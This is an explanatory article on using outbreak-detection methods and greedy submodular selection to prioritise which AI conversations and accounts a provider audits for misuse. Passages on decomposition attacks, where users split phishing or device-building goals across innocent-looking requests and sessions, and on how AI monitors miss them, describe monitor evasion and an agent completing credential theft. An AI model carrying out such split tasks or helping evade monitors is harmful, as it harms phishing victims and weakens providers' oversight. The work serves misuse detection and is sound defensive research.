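# Outbreak detection as a method for choosing which AI interactions to audit first

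## Limited review of AI conversations and the outbreak-detection idea

In computer science, outbreak detection is the problem of choosing a few points in a network to monitor so that anything spreading through it is detected early. In 2007, Jure Leskovec and colleagues described the problem and a way to solve it in *Cost-effective Outbreak Detection in Networks*, using drinking-water pipes and blogs as their two cases. Companies that offer AI models to the public have a problem that looks similar. Their users have far more conversations than anyone can read, and a small share involve fraud, hacking or other prohibited uses, so the staff who look for misuse must decide where to look first.

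An *audit* is an expensive review, by a person or a strong AI model, of one piece of this traffic. That piece is the *unit of review*, and it may be a conversation, an account, a group of accounts the company can link, or a stretch of one account's history. Auditors are often looking for a *misuse campaign*, a series of harmful or forbidden uses that serve one purpose. A campaign is larger than any single unit and often runs across many accounts. The person or organisation behind it is its *operator*.

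### How providers review traffic

AI providers report that software scans their traffic and that people read very little of it. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, lists its automated tools in *Transparency and content moderation*: classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and hash-matching, which compares files with the digital fingerprints of known forbidden ones. A classifier sorts items into classes, here harmful and harmless, usually by scoring them. Staff may then review what the tools flag. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, runs several classifiers at once, each for a particular kind of violation. According to Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), these classifiers have to process trillions of tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) without using too much computing power or penalising harmless users.

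Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues point out in *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (2025) that some misuse is visible only in aggregate, so scores on single exchanges can miss it. They add that having people read the traffic no classifier has flagged is impractical at scale and raises privacy concerns. In their system at Anthropic, a language model condenses each interaction into a few hundred tokens, then summarises hundreds of these summaries together, usually for one user, and assigns the result a level of harm. Reviewers read the reports rated most harmful and check the interactions cited in them. When staff compared summaries of single interactions with the originals, they judged 96% of the summaries accurate enough to decide whether harm was present.

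OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* describes how reviewers read flagged activity together with the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time. Depending on the case, they may dismiss it, escalate it or ban the user, including that user's other accounts. Anthropic also has a team for serious cases. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, its investigators work out what the actor was doing and how, try to identify them, ban the accounts involved and use the findings to improve the classifiers. An audit that leads to such an investigation can therefore achieve far more than the removal of one account.

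Close reading of this kind can cover only a small fraction of enforcement. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* lists 11.4 million banned accounts for January to June 2026, or about 63,000 a day, which is more than any team of investigators works through. That total includes bans for breaking the terms of service and the rules on supported regions, so it isn't a count of misuse campaigns. The company received 398,000 appeals in the same months and overturned 42,000 bans.

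### Ranking by risk score

The obvious way to choose which conversations to audit first is to rank them by a classifier's harm scores. Iris Content Guard, a classifier that the AI company Reflection released in November 2026, is made for this use. It takes a user's request, with or without the assistant's response, and returns 14 scores between 0 and 1, one for each category of harm, such as fraud, cyber offence or biological weapons (Ovalle, Proud and colleagues, *Iris Content Guard*, 2026). It generates no text, so it needs little enough computation to run on every message. A review team can sort its logged conversations by the highest of the 14 scores and set the cutoff to match the number its reviewers can handle.

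Sorting by score requires scores that are spread out, but reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before giving a verdict, tend to produce probabilities close to 0 or 1. A stricter cutoff then excludes many real violations along with the false alarms. Ovalle and colleagues compared the models at a cutoff that flagged no more than 5% of safe items. Iris caught 78.6% of harmful requests and 93.2% of harmful responses. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a general-purpose model, caught 46.6% of harmful requests at this stricter setting, although it almost equalled Iris on requests when each model used its default decision. All the test conversations were in English, and none involved an AI agent using tools.

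Nearly half of the requests in that test were harmful, a far higher share than in live traffic. Suppose a provider receives a million requests and one in a thousand is harmful. At the same rates, Iris would flag 786 harmful requests and about 50,000 harmless ones. A team with time for 500 audits would have to raise the cutoff until only the 500 highest-scoring requests remained.

Better classifiers would reduce false alarms, but they would not prevent redundant audits. Suppose auditors can review ten conversations a day, and one operator uses 200 accounts to send variants of the same request for a phishing email. The variants score between 0.97 and 0.99, and the day's ten highest-scoring conversations all come from these accounts. One audit is enough to reveal the campaign, and an investigator can then find most of the other accounts by searching the logs for the shared wording. A second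 audit may confirm the pattern, but the tenth adds almost nothing, and a conversation scored at 0.90, in which someone else is drafting extortion letters, goes unread. This can happen even if all ten scores are correct, because each score describes one conversation on its own, while the value of an audit depends on what the other audits have already found.

Chatbot logs can contain many copies of the same message. Zeng, Hasan and He (2026), in *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?*, studied 777,453 English conversations from 2023, collected on public sites where people try out and compare chatbots. Of the user messages flagged in their study, 37.4% repeated an earlier flagged message word for word. Jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to override a model's restrictions, repeated most. Their 6,403 flags came from only 2,199 distinct texts, an average of almost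 three flags per text, and one template accounted for 191 of them. These figures leave out paraphrases, so they understate how much the messages had in common. After one copy of a prompt has been audited, auditing another reveals less about that prompt. But identical wording does not prove that one operator sent every copy, because visitors to such sites often paste in well-known prompts from the web, and the 191 copies of that template may have come from 191 different people.

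Moderators of web discussions have the same difficulty, and Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of changing the order in which messages are read. *CST* gives the example of three abusive messages and time to read two. The two with the highest risk scores both tell the victim to leave a team, and the third mocks the victim's accent, so a moderator who reads by score sees the same attack twice. The paper's method instead groups messages by similarity of meaning and takes the riskiest from each group in turn. With the scores, discussions and amount of reading held fixed, this method found up to 3.3 percentage points more of the harmful messages than reading by score.

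That gain is modest, and it is the best case among the budgets they tried. The measure probably understates the method's value to a provider, though, because it counts a second message about the team as much as the first message about the accent. Taking turns doesn't account for how much a group is worth. A large fraud operation and a lone crank each get a turn, regardless of how soon an audit would expose either of them or how much damage would follow in the meantime.

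### Water pipes and blogs

Leskovec and colleagues built their method for problems in which the value of a choice is what it adds to the choices already made. In their water problem, a contaminant may enter a city's pipes at any of thousands of junctions, and the utility can afford only a few sensors. A sensor on a busy main detects many possible contaminations. A second sensor just downstream detects nearly the same ones, a little later, so it adds almost nothing once the first is in place, however good it would have been alone. A sensor in a quiet district may then be the better purchase. Their blog problem is similar. Stories start on one blog and spread as other bloggers link to them, and a reader with limited time wants to learn of as many stories as possible, early. Five popular blogs that all pick up the same stories are therefore a poor choice for that reader.

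A *scenario* is one possible event, with a probability and a record of when each point in the network would reveal it. For the water utility, a scenario might be a contaminant entering the network at the north reservoir at six in the morning. For an AI provider, it might be a phishing campaign that begins on Monday and uses accounts A and B.

A *cascade* is the spread of one thing from node to node over time. If a blogger posts a rumour on Monday, two others link to it on Tuesday and ten more on Wednesday, those thirteen posts form a cascade. A jailbreak prompt that users copy from each other would form one too. Engineers who build safety filters also use the word for a chain of classifiers in which a cheap model screens everything and passes the doubtful cases to a more expensive one. That meaning is unrelated to outbreak detection, which deals with things that spread.

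*Detection time* is the delay between the start of a scenario and the moment when an audit of a given unit would reveal it. If a phishing campaign starts on Monday, and account A sends its first revealing request on Tuesday and account B on Friday, the detection time is one day at A and four days at B. It is infinite at an account with no part in the campaign. The detection time for a set of audits is the earliest one in the set, so auditing A and B together still gives one day.

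The *budget* is the maximum total cost of the selection. Forty hours of reviewers' time would cover 240 conversations at ten minutes each, or ten accounts with long histories at four hours each. Costs also vary in the original problems. Stanford's course notes on the method, *Outbreak Detection in Networks*, mention that big blogs take longer to read and that sensors in remote places cost more to install.

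The method relies mainly on two mathematical properties of the measure of value. A measure is *monotone* if it never falls when a unit joins the selection. For example, adding B to a selection that already contains A doesn't change when the phishing campaign is exposed, so the value stays the same. A measure is *submodular* if it has diminishing returns, which means that a unit adds at least as much value to one selection as to any larger selection that includes everything in the first. B adds value to an empty selection because it would expose the phishing by Friday, but it adds nothing once A is selected. Account C, which belongs to a separate extortion campaign, adds the same value whether or not A is selected.

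*Efficient Sensor Placement Optimization for Securing Large Water Distribution Networks* (2008), a companion study on deliberate contamination, shows that a large class of realistic goals is submodular, including faster detection and fewer people drinking contaminated water. With a submodular goal, planners don't have to compare every possible selection, which is infeasible for any network of realistic size. They can instead add whichever unit contributes most, one at a time, and achieve at least about 63% of the best possible value when all units cost the same.

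### What has to hold for audits

An AI provider could borrow all of this if audits behaved like sensors. There are three questions to settle before it does.

Audits may not always have diminishing returns. A sensor that registers poison is conclusive on its own, but a single audit may not be. Sumers and colleagues give the example of a user who has Claude click a button on a website. The user may be testing the site or running a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with fake clicks. Each interaction looks innocent, and a reviewer can see the pattern only after reading many of them. A later audit can then be worth more than an earlier one, which is the reverse of submodularity. Summarising all of a user's activity avoids this problem by enlarging the unit of review, as long as the evidence lies within one account. A click farm spread thinly over fifty accounts would bring it back.

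The method takes the scenarios, their probabilities and their detection times as given, but an AI provider may not be able to estimate them. Engineers can get them for water networks by simulating the flow through the pipes, and for blogs they can use an archive of dated posts. A provider has records of the misuse campaigns it caught. The campaigns it missed are also in its logs, but they are unlabelled, and some misuse will be of a kind that nobody has listed. For example, Anthropic's summarising system flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, which its written specification of harms had not explicitly covered.

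Campaigns may change once somebody audits them. In a water network, a poisoner may choose where to strike, but the water then carries the poison along the same pipes whether or not there is a sensor at the next junction. Audits of AI interactions lead to bans, and a banned operator can open new accounts, reword the prompts or slow down. OpenAI takes steps to detect and stop new accounts after a ban, which suggests that some banned users try to return. If operators change their behaviour in response to where the auditors look, the detection times used to choose the audits may no longer be right once the provider has acted on them.

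## Scoring a set of audits by the harm it averts

Whether audits have diminishing returns depends on how a provider measures what they achieve. The outbreak-detection method scores a selection of units by the harm it would prevent, averaged over the scenarios that might occur. *Efficient Sensor Placement Optimization for Securing Large Water Distribution Networks* defines this score in full for water sensors, and only the terms need to change for AI traffic.

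### The formula

Each scenario i has a probability, P(i), and each unit of review s has a detection time in that scenario, T(i, s). For a selection of units, A, only the earliest detection counts:

T(i, A) = the smallest T(i, s) among the units s in A

The score also needs a *penalty*, πᵢ(t), which is the harm done in scenario i if detection comes at time t. The penalty can take any form as long as it never falls as t increases, since detecting a campaign later cannot undo harm it has already done. If nobody ever detects the scenario, the penalty is πᵢ(∞). The *averted harm* is the difference between that figure and the penalty at the time of detection, and the score of a selection is its average over all scenarios, weighted by their probabilities:

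R(A) = Σᵢ P(i) × [πᵢ(∞) − πᵢ(T(i, A))]

An empty selection averts nothing and scores 0.

Suppose the phishing campaign from the earlier example would harm 100 people a day and the extortion campaign 50 people a day, each for ten days. The provider estimates their probabilities at 0.6 and 0.4, respectively. We number the accounts here because A now stands for a whole selection.

| Account | Campaign | Detection time | Averted harm if the campaign occurs | Score if audited alone |
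|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Phishing | 1 day | 1,000 − 100 = 900 | 0.6 × 900 = 540 |
| 2 | Phishing | 4 days | 1,000 − 400 = 600 | 0.6 × 600 = 360 |
| 3 | Extortion | 2 days | 500 − 100 = 400 | 0.4 × 400 = 160 |

A team with time for two audits would score 700 by reading accounts 1 and 3. Accounts 1 and 2 have the highest individual scores but together score only 540, because reading account 1 exposes the phishing after one day whether or not anyone reads account 2.

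In the water problem, the probabilities add up to one because the planners assume a single contamination with an unknown starting point. A provider faces many campaigns at once, but the formula still works if P(i) is the chance that campaign i is under way, because expected harms can be summed whether or not the campaigns overlap in time.

The formula also assumes that somebody acts immediately on detection. A utility can shut off the water, but an AI provider may need days to investigate before it bans anyone. It is easy to add a fixed delay to the formula. If the investigation takes three days, an audit of account 1 stops the phishing on day four and averts 600 harms instead of 900.

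### Choosing the penalty

Stanford's course notes give three standard penalties, and each has a counterpart in misuse.

The simplest penalty is 0 if the scenario is ever detected and 1 otherwise. R(A) is then the expected number of campaigns the audits uncover. This penalty requires the least information, but it doesn't account for how large a campaign is or how early the audits find it.

A second penalty is the delay before detection, πᵢ(t) = t, with some maximum for scenarios that go undetected. The score is then the number of days by which the audits shorten the campaigns. This rewards early detection but ignores severity, since a day of spam counts as much as a day of extortion.

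The third is the number of people affected by time t. In a phishing campaign, these are the people who have received the emails or lost money to them. This number is closest to what a provider cares about and the hardest to measure, because the provider sees the emails being drafted but not who receives them. The provider may have to count harmful responses instead. The mathematics also allows a penalty that doesn't rise steadily. Someone who seeks help with a biological weapon may harm nobody for months, so the penalty can stay at zero until the planned attack and then jump.

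The choice of score makes a large difference to what gets found. *Efficient Sensor Placement Optimization for Securing Large Water Distribution Networks* compares placements of 20 sensors in a network of 12,527 junctions. Sensors chosen to protect the population reduced the number of people affected by 83% but detected only 34% of contaminations. Sensors chosen to detect the most contaminations found 45% of them but reduced the number of people affected by only 50%. The results differ because most contaminations in this network stay local, while a few reach a large part of it. If misuse campaigns vary as much in size, a safety team that judges itself by the number of campaigns it finds will miss a lot of harm it could have prevented.

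A planner can also combine penalties by giving each a weight and adding the scores. In the same network, one such combination detected 42% of contaminations and reduced the number of people affected by 78%, close to the best result for each measure.

Whichever penalty a provider picks, the score measures harm averted, so a selection can score close to the best while leaving much more harm than necessary. In a smaller network of 129 junctions, a contamination would affect 899.7 people on average if there were no sensors. Ten sensors, chosen one at a time for the largest gain, reduced this to 91.3. A separate calculation showed that no ten sensors could bring it below 73.8. The chosen sensors therefore achieved about 98% of the best possible reduction, but they may have left 24% more people affected than the best selection would. The study also proves that no fast algorithm can be guaranteed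 to come within any fixed factor of the lowest remaining harm, unless P = NP, which few computer scientists believe. The method's guarantee therefore covers only the harm a provider averts.

### Why the score has diminishing returns

The proof starts with a single scenario, in which each unit has a fixed value equal to the harm that auditing it alone would avert. Because the penalty never falls with time, the unit with the earliest detection time has the highest value. The value of a selection is therefore the highest value among its units. In the phishing scenario, the three accounts are worth 900, 600 and 0, and every selection that includes account 1 is worth 900.

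Suppose a larger selection contains a smaller one. Let m be the highest value in the smaller selection and M the highest in the larger, so M is at least m. We then add a new unit with value v to both.

- If v is no higher than m, neither selection gains anything.
- If v is higher than m but no higher than M, the small selection gains v − m and the larger one gains nothing.
- If v is higher than M, the small selection gains v − m and the larger one gains v − M, which is no more.

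Adding an audit to a selection never raises the score by more than adding it to a smaller selection contained in the first, so the score is submodular. Adding an audit also never lowers the score, so the score is monotone.

R(A) is the sum of the scenarios' scores, each weighted by its probability. Monotonicity and submodularity are both inequalities, and an inequality that holds for every scenario's score also holds for a sum of those scores with nonnegative weights. So R(A) is monotone and submodular for any probabilities, any detection times and any penalty that never falls with time.

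The proof uses only the penalties and a table with a row for each scenario and a column for each unit, so it doesn't depend on pipes, links or contagion. The engineers needed the pipe network only to fill in the table. They simulated 3.6 million contaminations of the 12,527-junction network. The full record of concentrations would have taken up 47 terabytes, but the detection times and penalties took up about 16 gigabytes and were enough to compute the exact score of any placement.

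This matters for AI misuse because many campaigns don't spread the way a contaminant does. When one operator runs 200 accounts, no account infects another, but each has a time at which an audit would reveal the campaign, and the proof requires only those times. Detection times for a jailbreak prompt that users copy from each other can go in the same table.

The proof assumes the table is fixed, so it doesn't cover operators who change plans after a ban. It also doesn't depend on the entries being accurate. A score computed from wild guesses is still submodular, but the units chosen with it may not be worth auditing.

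### Audits that miss

So far, we have assumed that an audit of account 1 is certain to reveal the phishing. In practice, a reviewer may miss it because they are tired or because the operator presented the emails as material for a security course. Most methods for placing water sensors similarly assume that the sensors are perfect, according to *Designing Contamination Warning Systems for Municipal Water Networks Using Imperfect Sensors*.

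The proof still holds when audits can miss. A pattern of misses specifies which audits fail, for example none, or only the audit of account 1. Within one pattern, the failed audits have infinite detection times, so the score is of the kind just described. The expected score is the average over all possible patterns, weighted by their probabilities, so it is also monotone and submodular.

The argument holds even if the misses aren't independent. For example, if the security-course story deceives either every reviewer or none, the list contains one pattern in which all phishing audits fail and one in which they all succeed. However, the probabilities of the patterns must not depend on what the provider selects. They would if reviewers grew careless as their workload increased.

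The mathematics still holds when audits can miss, but the best selection can change. Suppose each audit in the example has a 50% chance of missing, independently of the others. Accounts 1 and 2 together now score 360, because the audit of account 2 sometimes exposes the phishing when the audit of account 1 does not. Accounts 1 and 3 score 350. A second audit of the phishing campaign, which added nothing when audits were perfect, now adds slightly more than a first audit of the extortion. If the two phishing audits always succeed or fail together, accounts 1 and 2 score only 270, and the team should go back to accounts 1 and 3. A provider therefore needs to know how often its audits miss and whether they tend to miss the same things.

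Berry, Carr and colleagues, in *On the Placement of Imperfect Sensors in Municipal Water Networks*, measured how much harm results from ignoring misses when placing sensors. They gave each sensor a fixed chance of missing a contamination, between 25% and 80% depending on its location, and treated the misses as independent. The chance that a given sensor is the first to raise the alarm is the chance that it works multiplied by the chance that every sensor the contaminant reached earlier has failed. On average, in a network of about 400 junctions, 63 people would fall ill under the best placement for perfect sensors if the sensors really were perfect. With realistic failure rates, 298 people fell ill under the same placement, and 182 under a placement chosen with the failures in mind.

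These results assume that the water stops flowing as soon as a sensor detects contamination. The advantage shrinks when the response is slow or when there are many sensors to place. Few providers can audit more than a tiny part of their traffic, so a slow response probably matters more to them than having many sensors.

In an example from the same paper, most of the expected harm comes from contamination that goes undetected. Three sensors have a 30%, 20% and 15% chance of being the first to detect a contamination, and the resulting harm is 100, 200 and 300 units respectively. There is a 35% chance that all three fail, in which case the harm is 5,000. The expected harm is 1,865, of which 1,750 comes from the case where all three fail. When an undetected campaign is this much worse than one discovered late, adding a backup audit averts more harm than running an audit slightly earlier.

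### How well a transcript reveals misuse

To use the score, a provider needs to know how often auditing a harmful conversation reveals the harm, and how far into the conversation the harm becomes detectable. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, measured both for automated reviewers. They built a set of about 6,200 transcripts in which an AI agent works with tools such as email and web search, and tested 17 configurations of AI monitor, which differed in their instructions and how much of the conversation they were given.

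*Decomposition attacks*, in which a user splits a harmful goal into requests that look innocent individually, are the part of the benchmark closest to a misuse campaign. In one transcript of 72 messages, the user asks the agent to look up a company's employee portal, draft an email in the style of its IT department and open an email account under the name ITemp. A reviewer who stopped there might suspect something but couldn't be sure. At message 25 the agent sets out to send the email to employees. It then collects the passwords that come back, logs in, and sends the stolen data to the attacker at message 68.

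Pramod and colleagues call messages 25 to 68 the *harm window*. It starts when the agent first commits to anything harmful and ends when the agent carries out the attacker's goal. A monitor gets credit for timing only if its first flag falls inside this window.

When limited to flagging at most 10% of harmless transcripts, most of the monitors caught between 78% and 96% of the decomposition attacks. A monitor that saw only the current message caught 78%, and one that saw the whole conversation up to that point caught 96%. These figures come from Gemma 4 26B-A4B, a fairly small open-weight model, so a stronger model may well do better. The monitors did much worse on timing. Only 14% to 50% of the attacks received their first flag within the window. Nearly all the other detected attacks were flagged too early, many of them at preparatory steps that caused no direct harm.

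An early flag is a serious fault in a monitor that blocks conversations automatically, because it interrupts people on weak evidence. In an audit, an early flag does little damage if the auditor keeps watching the account and sees the harm when it comes, but an auditor who dismisses the case will miss the campaign. Pramod and colleagues didn't test what human reviewers do with such flags, so the true rate at which audits reveal this kind of misuse could be anywhere between the low figures for timing and the high figures for detection.

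The monitors also had trouble with refusals. The benchmark includes transcripts in which the assistant refuses the harmful request at the start of what would have been the harm window. On most models, monitors that judged the assistant's actions still flagged 28% to 48% of these transcripts. Pramod and colleagues count the flags as errors, since the assistant did nothing wrong. But the flags could be useful to a team looking for campaigns, because a refused request can lead to an operator whose other accounts were more successful.

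The benchmark is probably easier than live traffic. A single Gemma model wrote the assistant messages and tool results that complete each transcript, and nobody in the main test was trying to evade the monitors. Other AI models marked where the harm in the decomposition attacks began, and when two different models marked the same 40 transcripts, they chose the same message in 67.5% of them. A provider could use the benchmark to compare ways of reviewing, but it should estimate its own miss rates by having people re-read a sample of its audited conversations.

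### Campaigns that one audit cannot reveal

The proof requires each unit in the table to have some chance of revealing the scenario by itself. The click farm in the earlier example breaks this condition. In the simplest such case, auditors recognise a campaign only after reading two of its accounts, so reading either account alone is worth 0 and reading both is worth 1.

This can severely degrade greedy selection, which repeatedly adds the unit with the largest gain. At the first step, auditing either account gains nothing. If a single audit of some trivial campaign gains 0.01, greedy selection chooses that audit, then moves to the next trivial campaign, and may use its entire budget this way. The best selection would have been worth a hundred times as much as any one of these audits, and no guarantee limits the loss.

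There is good evidence that misuse can be spread out like this. Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, had AI agents produce the parts of a phishing kit or an incendiary device in separate sessions, so that no session contained the whole plan. When a detector judged each session on its own, 96.2% of its alarms were correct, but it caught only 44.6% of the attacks. It caught 75.0% when it pooled the evidence from all of a user's sessions. The test covered only these two kinds of harm, and the attackers always kept the same user ID and never tried to adapt.

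One solution is therefore to pool the evidence by reviewing a larger unit, as with the click farm. Each audit then requires more resources, and the approach fails when the operator splits the work among accounts that the provider cannot link.

The other solution is to change the score. Suppose auditors need to read k accounts to recognise a campaign, and they have read n of them. Instead of giving no credit until n reaches k, give partial credit:

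credit = min(n, k) / k

With k = 2, the first account earns half the credit, the second earns the other half, and the third earns nothing. The score is submodular because the gain from an additional account never increases. Since the first account already earns credit, greedy selection has a basis for choosing it. *Tight Approximation Bounds for Maximum Multi-Coverage* (2019) uses the same measure without the division by k, counting how many of the chosen sets contain an element, up to a fixed limit.

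However, the guarantee then applies to the partial credit, which is never lower than the true value and can be far higher. For example, a provider might have time for ten audits and face ten equally harmful campaigns with two known accounts each. It is certain that the first account in each campaign belongs there and 90% sure about the second. Each confirmed account earns half a credit, but the team recognises a campaign only after confirming both. A first account therefore earns 0.5 in expected credit and a second earns 0.45, so greedy selection audits the first account of all ten campaigns. This earns 5 in credit, the most any selection can earn, but the team recognises no campaigns. Auditing both accounts in five campaigns would earn 4.75 in expected credit and recognise 4.5 campaigns on average.

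Partial credit is more reasonable if a single audit is useful on its own. For example, an auditor who finds one suspicious account may watch it more closely or search the logs for others like it. A provider can check its records to see how often one inconclusive audit led to the discovery of a campaign. If this rarely happened, the team would do better to treat each pair of accounts as one unit that takes more effort to audit.

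### Charging for false alarms

An audit can also accuse innocent people. Suppose a team audits 240 conversations, ten of which belong to campaigns, and its reviewers catch 90% of harmful conversations and wrongly flag 10% of harmless ones. They will catch nine of the ten, but they will also flag 23 conversations from people who did nothing wrong. Each of those 23 flags may lead to a pointless investigation or a mistaken ban.

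Reviewers can reduce false alarms by demanding stronger evidence, but they will then miss more real problems. Water utilities face the same trade-off. Berry and colleagues expect a utility to start ignoring its sensors if they raise a false alarm more than once every few months, and they note that a threshold strict enough to prevent this may cause the sensors to miss half or more of all real contaminations. Misses are easier to handle mathematically than false alarms, because they leave the score monotone and submodular.

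If a provider instead subtracts a penalty for false alarms from the score, the score is no longer monotone, because adding a unit to the selection can lower it. For example, accounts 1 and 3 scored 700 with perfect audits. Adding account 4, which belongs to a harmless customer, averts no further harm. If there is a 10% chance that the auditor wrongly flags the account, and the provider puts the damage at 200, the expected penalty is 20 and the score falls to 680. The score is still submodular, since the penalty for account 4 is the same whatever else the team reads, but the guarantee of 63% of the best possible value applies only to monotone scores.

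A simpler way to deal with false alarms is to cap them. Berry and colleagues give each location an expected rate of false alarms and require that the total for the selected locations stay below a limit. A provider could likewise cap the expected number of wrongful flags per week. The score doesn't change, but the selection algorithm then has to stay within both the cap and the budget of reviewers' time.

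False alarms can also interfere with real detections. A utility with one truck may send it to check a false alarm on one side of the city while the poison enters on the other. Berry and colleagues treat such a contamination as if no sensor had detected it. An AI provider with a small investigations team runs a similar risk if the team spends a week on an innocent customer while a real campaign continues. A score that includes this effect may also lose diminishing returns. The first false alarm occupies the team and can eliminate the value of every other audit, but a second one at the same time does no further damage. Adding a unit prone to false alarms then lowers the score of a small selection a lot, but doesn't lower the score of a larger one that already contains another such unit.

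## Greedy selection under a review budget and what its guarantee covers

There are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to choose ten accounts out of a thousand, so a provider can't score every possible set of audits. Greedy selection, which at each step adds the account that raises the score most, needs fewer than 10,000 score calculations to choose the ten.

### When every audit costs the same

Greedy selection never reverses a choice, so it can miss the best set. Suppose two campaigns under way would each harm 100 people, and a team has time for two audits. Account X belongs to someone who supplies prompts to both operators, and auditing it would avert 60 harms in each campaign. Auditing account Y would avert all 100 harms in one campaign, and auditing account Z would avert all 100 in the other. Greedy selection takes X first, because 120 is more than 100. It then adds Y or Z, which averts only 40 more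 harms, for a total of 160. Auditing Y and Z would have averted all 200.

Greedy selection loses 20% here. If the score is monotone and submodular and all units use the same amount of the review budget, greedy selection achieves at least 1 − 1/e (with e ≈ 2.718), or about 63%, of the best possible score, so it never loses more than about 37%. George Nemhauser, Laurence Wolsey and Marshall Fisher proved this in 1978, and *Submodular Optimization with Applications to Decision and Control* (2026) describes it as one of the best-known results in the field.

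The proof tracks the gap between the current score and the best possible score for k audits. Adding all k units of the best selection to the units already chosen would close the whole gap, because the combined set contains the best selection and adding units never lowers the score. With diminishing returns, the gains from adding each of the k units separately sum to at least the gain from adding them together, so at least one of them must close at least 1/k of the gap by itself. Greedy selection takes the unit with the largest gain, so it closes at least that much.

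With a budget of k audits, each greedy step leaves at most a fraction 1 − 1/k of the gap between the current score and the best possible score. An empty selection scores 0, so the gap starts as the entire best score, and after k steps at most (1 − 1/k)ᵏ of it remains. With two audits, at most a quarter remains, so greedy selection is guaranteed at least 75% of the best score. The guarantee is 65% with ten audits and falls towards 63%, but never below, as the number of audits grows.

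The step that adds up separate gains fails for the click farm, because neither account reveals anything until somebody has read both. If the separate gains always sum to at least a fraction γ of the joint gain, a weaker guarantee holds, and greedy selection achieves at least 1 − e^(−γ) of the best score, or 39% when γ is 0.5. *Submodular Optimization with Applications to Decision and Control* credits this result to Das and Kempe (2011). But γ has to hold for every possible group of units, so a single campaign that auditors can recognise only from two accounts together reduces it to zero. The weaker guarantee is therefore of little use against click farms, although it would help with audits that reinforce each other only slightly.

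No fast algorithm can guarantee more than 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, on every input. *A Refined Analysis of Submodular Greedy* (Kulik, Schwartz and Shachnai, 2021) cites two results that establish this limit. The first applies to algorithms that learn about the score only by evaluating particular selections. No such algorithm can guarantee more than 1 − 1/e if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of units. The second concerns *coverage*, where the score counts the items covered by at least one chosen unit. Even for this kind of score, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee more than 1 − 1/e unless P = NP.

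Coverage, the number of campaigns found, is the simplest of the scores described earlier, so a provider can't avoid the limit by simplifying its goal. But both results are about the worst possible inputs, and greedy selection usually does much better on real ones.

### When some audits take longer

When audits differ in length, greedy selection can pick by gain alone or by gain per hour. Stanford's course notes show that either rule can do arbitrarily badly, with an example for each that is easy to restate in terms of audits.

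Suppose a team has 40 hours for review. Reviewing one account history would take all 40 hours and prevent 101 harms, while reviewing each of 240 conversations would take ten minutes and prevent 100 separate harms. Picking by gain alone selects the account history and prevents 101 harms, when reviewing the conversations would prevent 24,000.

Picking by gain per hour fails in a different way. Suppose a team has 40 hours and only two units to choose from, a ten-minute conversation whose review would avert 2 harms and a 40-hour account history whose review would avert 240. Reviewing the conversation averts 12 harms per hour and reviewing the history averts 6, so the team reads the conversation first. That leaves 39 hours and 50 minutes, which is too little for the history, so the team averts 2 harms instead of 240.

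*CELF* (Cost-Effective Lazy Forward selection), which Leskovec and colleagues introduced in 2007, runs both rules and keeps whichever selection scores higher. In each of these examples, one rule finds the best selection and CELF keeps it. Both rules can do badly on the same input, but Leskovec and colleagues showed that the better of the two selections achieves at least half of 1 − 1/e, or about 32%, of the best possible score.

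To see why, suppose the gain-per-hour rule runs until it first reaches a unit of the best selection that no longer fits the budget. (If that never happens, the rule has chosen everything in the best selection.) If the reviewers worked overtime to audit this unit too, they would use more than the full budget, and the earlier proof, with hours in place of audits, shows that their score would be at least 63% of the best. Because of diminishing returns, that score is no more than the score of the selection without overtime plus the score of the overtime unit alone, so one of these two must be at least half of 63% of the best. If it is the overtime unit, the rule that ignores cost does at least as well, because it begins with the most valuable single unit that fits the budget.

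This argument is more pessimistic than necessary. Baliga, Xie and Byju (2026), in *Greedy+Singleton for knapsack-constrained monotone submodular maximization has approximation ratio exactly β*, proved that CELF always achieves at least 42.9% of the best score and that no higher guarantee holds for every input. Most earlier work studied a close relative of CELF that compares the gain-per-hour selection with the single most valuable unit. From 1999, researchers cited a guarantee of 39.3% for this rule, although the published proof had a gap. Tang, Tang and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting Modified Greedy Algorithm for Monotone Submodular Maximization with a Knapsack*, repaired the proof and raised the guarantee to 40.5%. Kulik and colleagues then found inputs on which the rule achieves only 42.945%, so the guarantee could not be raised much further.

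The worst inputs for CELF are unusual. In the ones Baliga and colleagues constructed, the best selection contains two large units that each use about 46% of the budget, and many small units overlap slightly with them. For a team with 40 hours, the large units could be two account histories that take 18 hours each and together expose many campaigns. The small units would be hundreds of short conversations, each exposing a few of the same campaigns in slightly less time per campaign. A team following the gain-per-hour rule would read conversations until it had too little time left for either history.

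The guarantee is better when every audit is short compared with the budget. If none takes more than a quarter of the available hours, picking by gain per hour achieves at least 53% of the best score without the other rule. This rises to 59% if none takes more than a tenth, such as four hours out of 40. For ten-minute conversations it is 63%, almost the same as when all audits take equal time. Unequal audit times therefore weaken the guarantee very little for a provider that reviews mainly conversations, but may weaken it more for one that reviews whole accounts.

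The guarantee also depends on small details of the program. When the unit with the highest gain per hour doesn't fit into the remaining time, the program should skip it and try the next. Baliga and colleagues show that stopping there instead lowers the guarantee from 42.9% to 35.8% for CELF's close relative. They also show that dividing the gain by any power of the audit time other than the first, such as its square root, removes the guarantee. An engineer who finds that gain per hour favours short audits too strongly might easily make such a change.

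Other methods have stronger guarantees but need more computation. *Bring Your Own Greedy"+Max* (2019) describes a rule that achieves at least half of the best score. It picks units by gain per hour, but at every step it also records the score it would get by adding the single most valuable unit that still fits, and it returns the best selection on record. Kulik and colleagues proved that running the gain-per-hour rule once from every starting pair of units guarantees the full 63%. The number of score calculations then grows with the fourth power of the number of units. A thousand accounts would require on the order of a trillion calculations, so this method is practical only for a short list.

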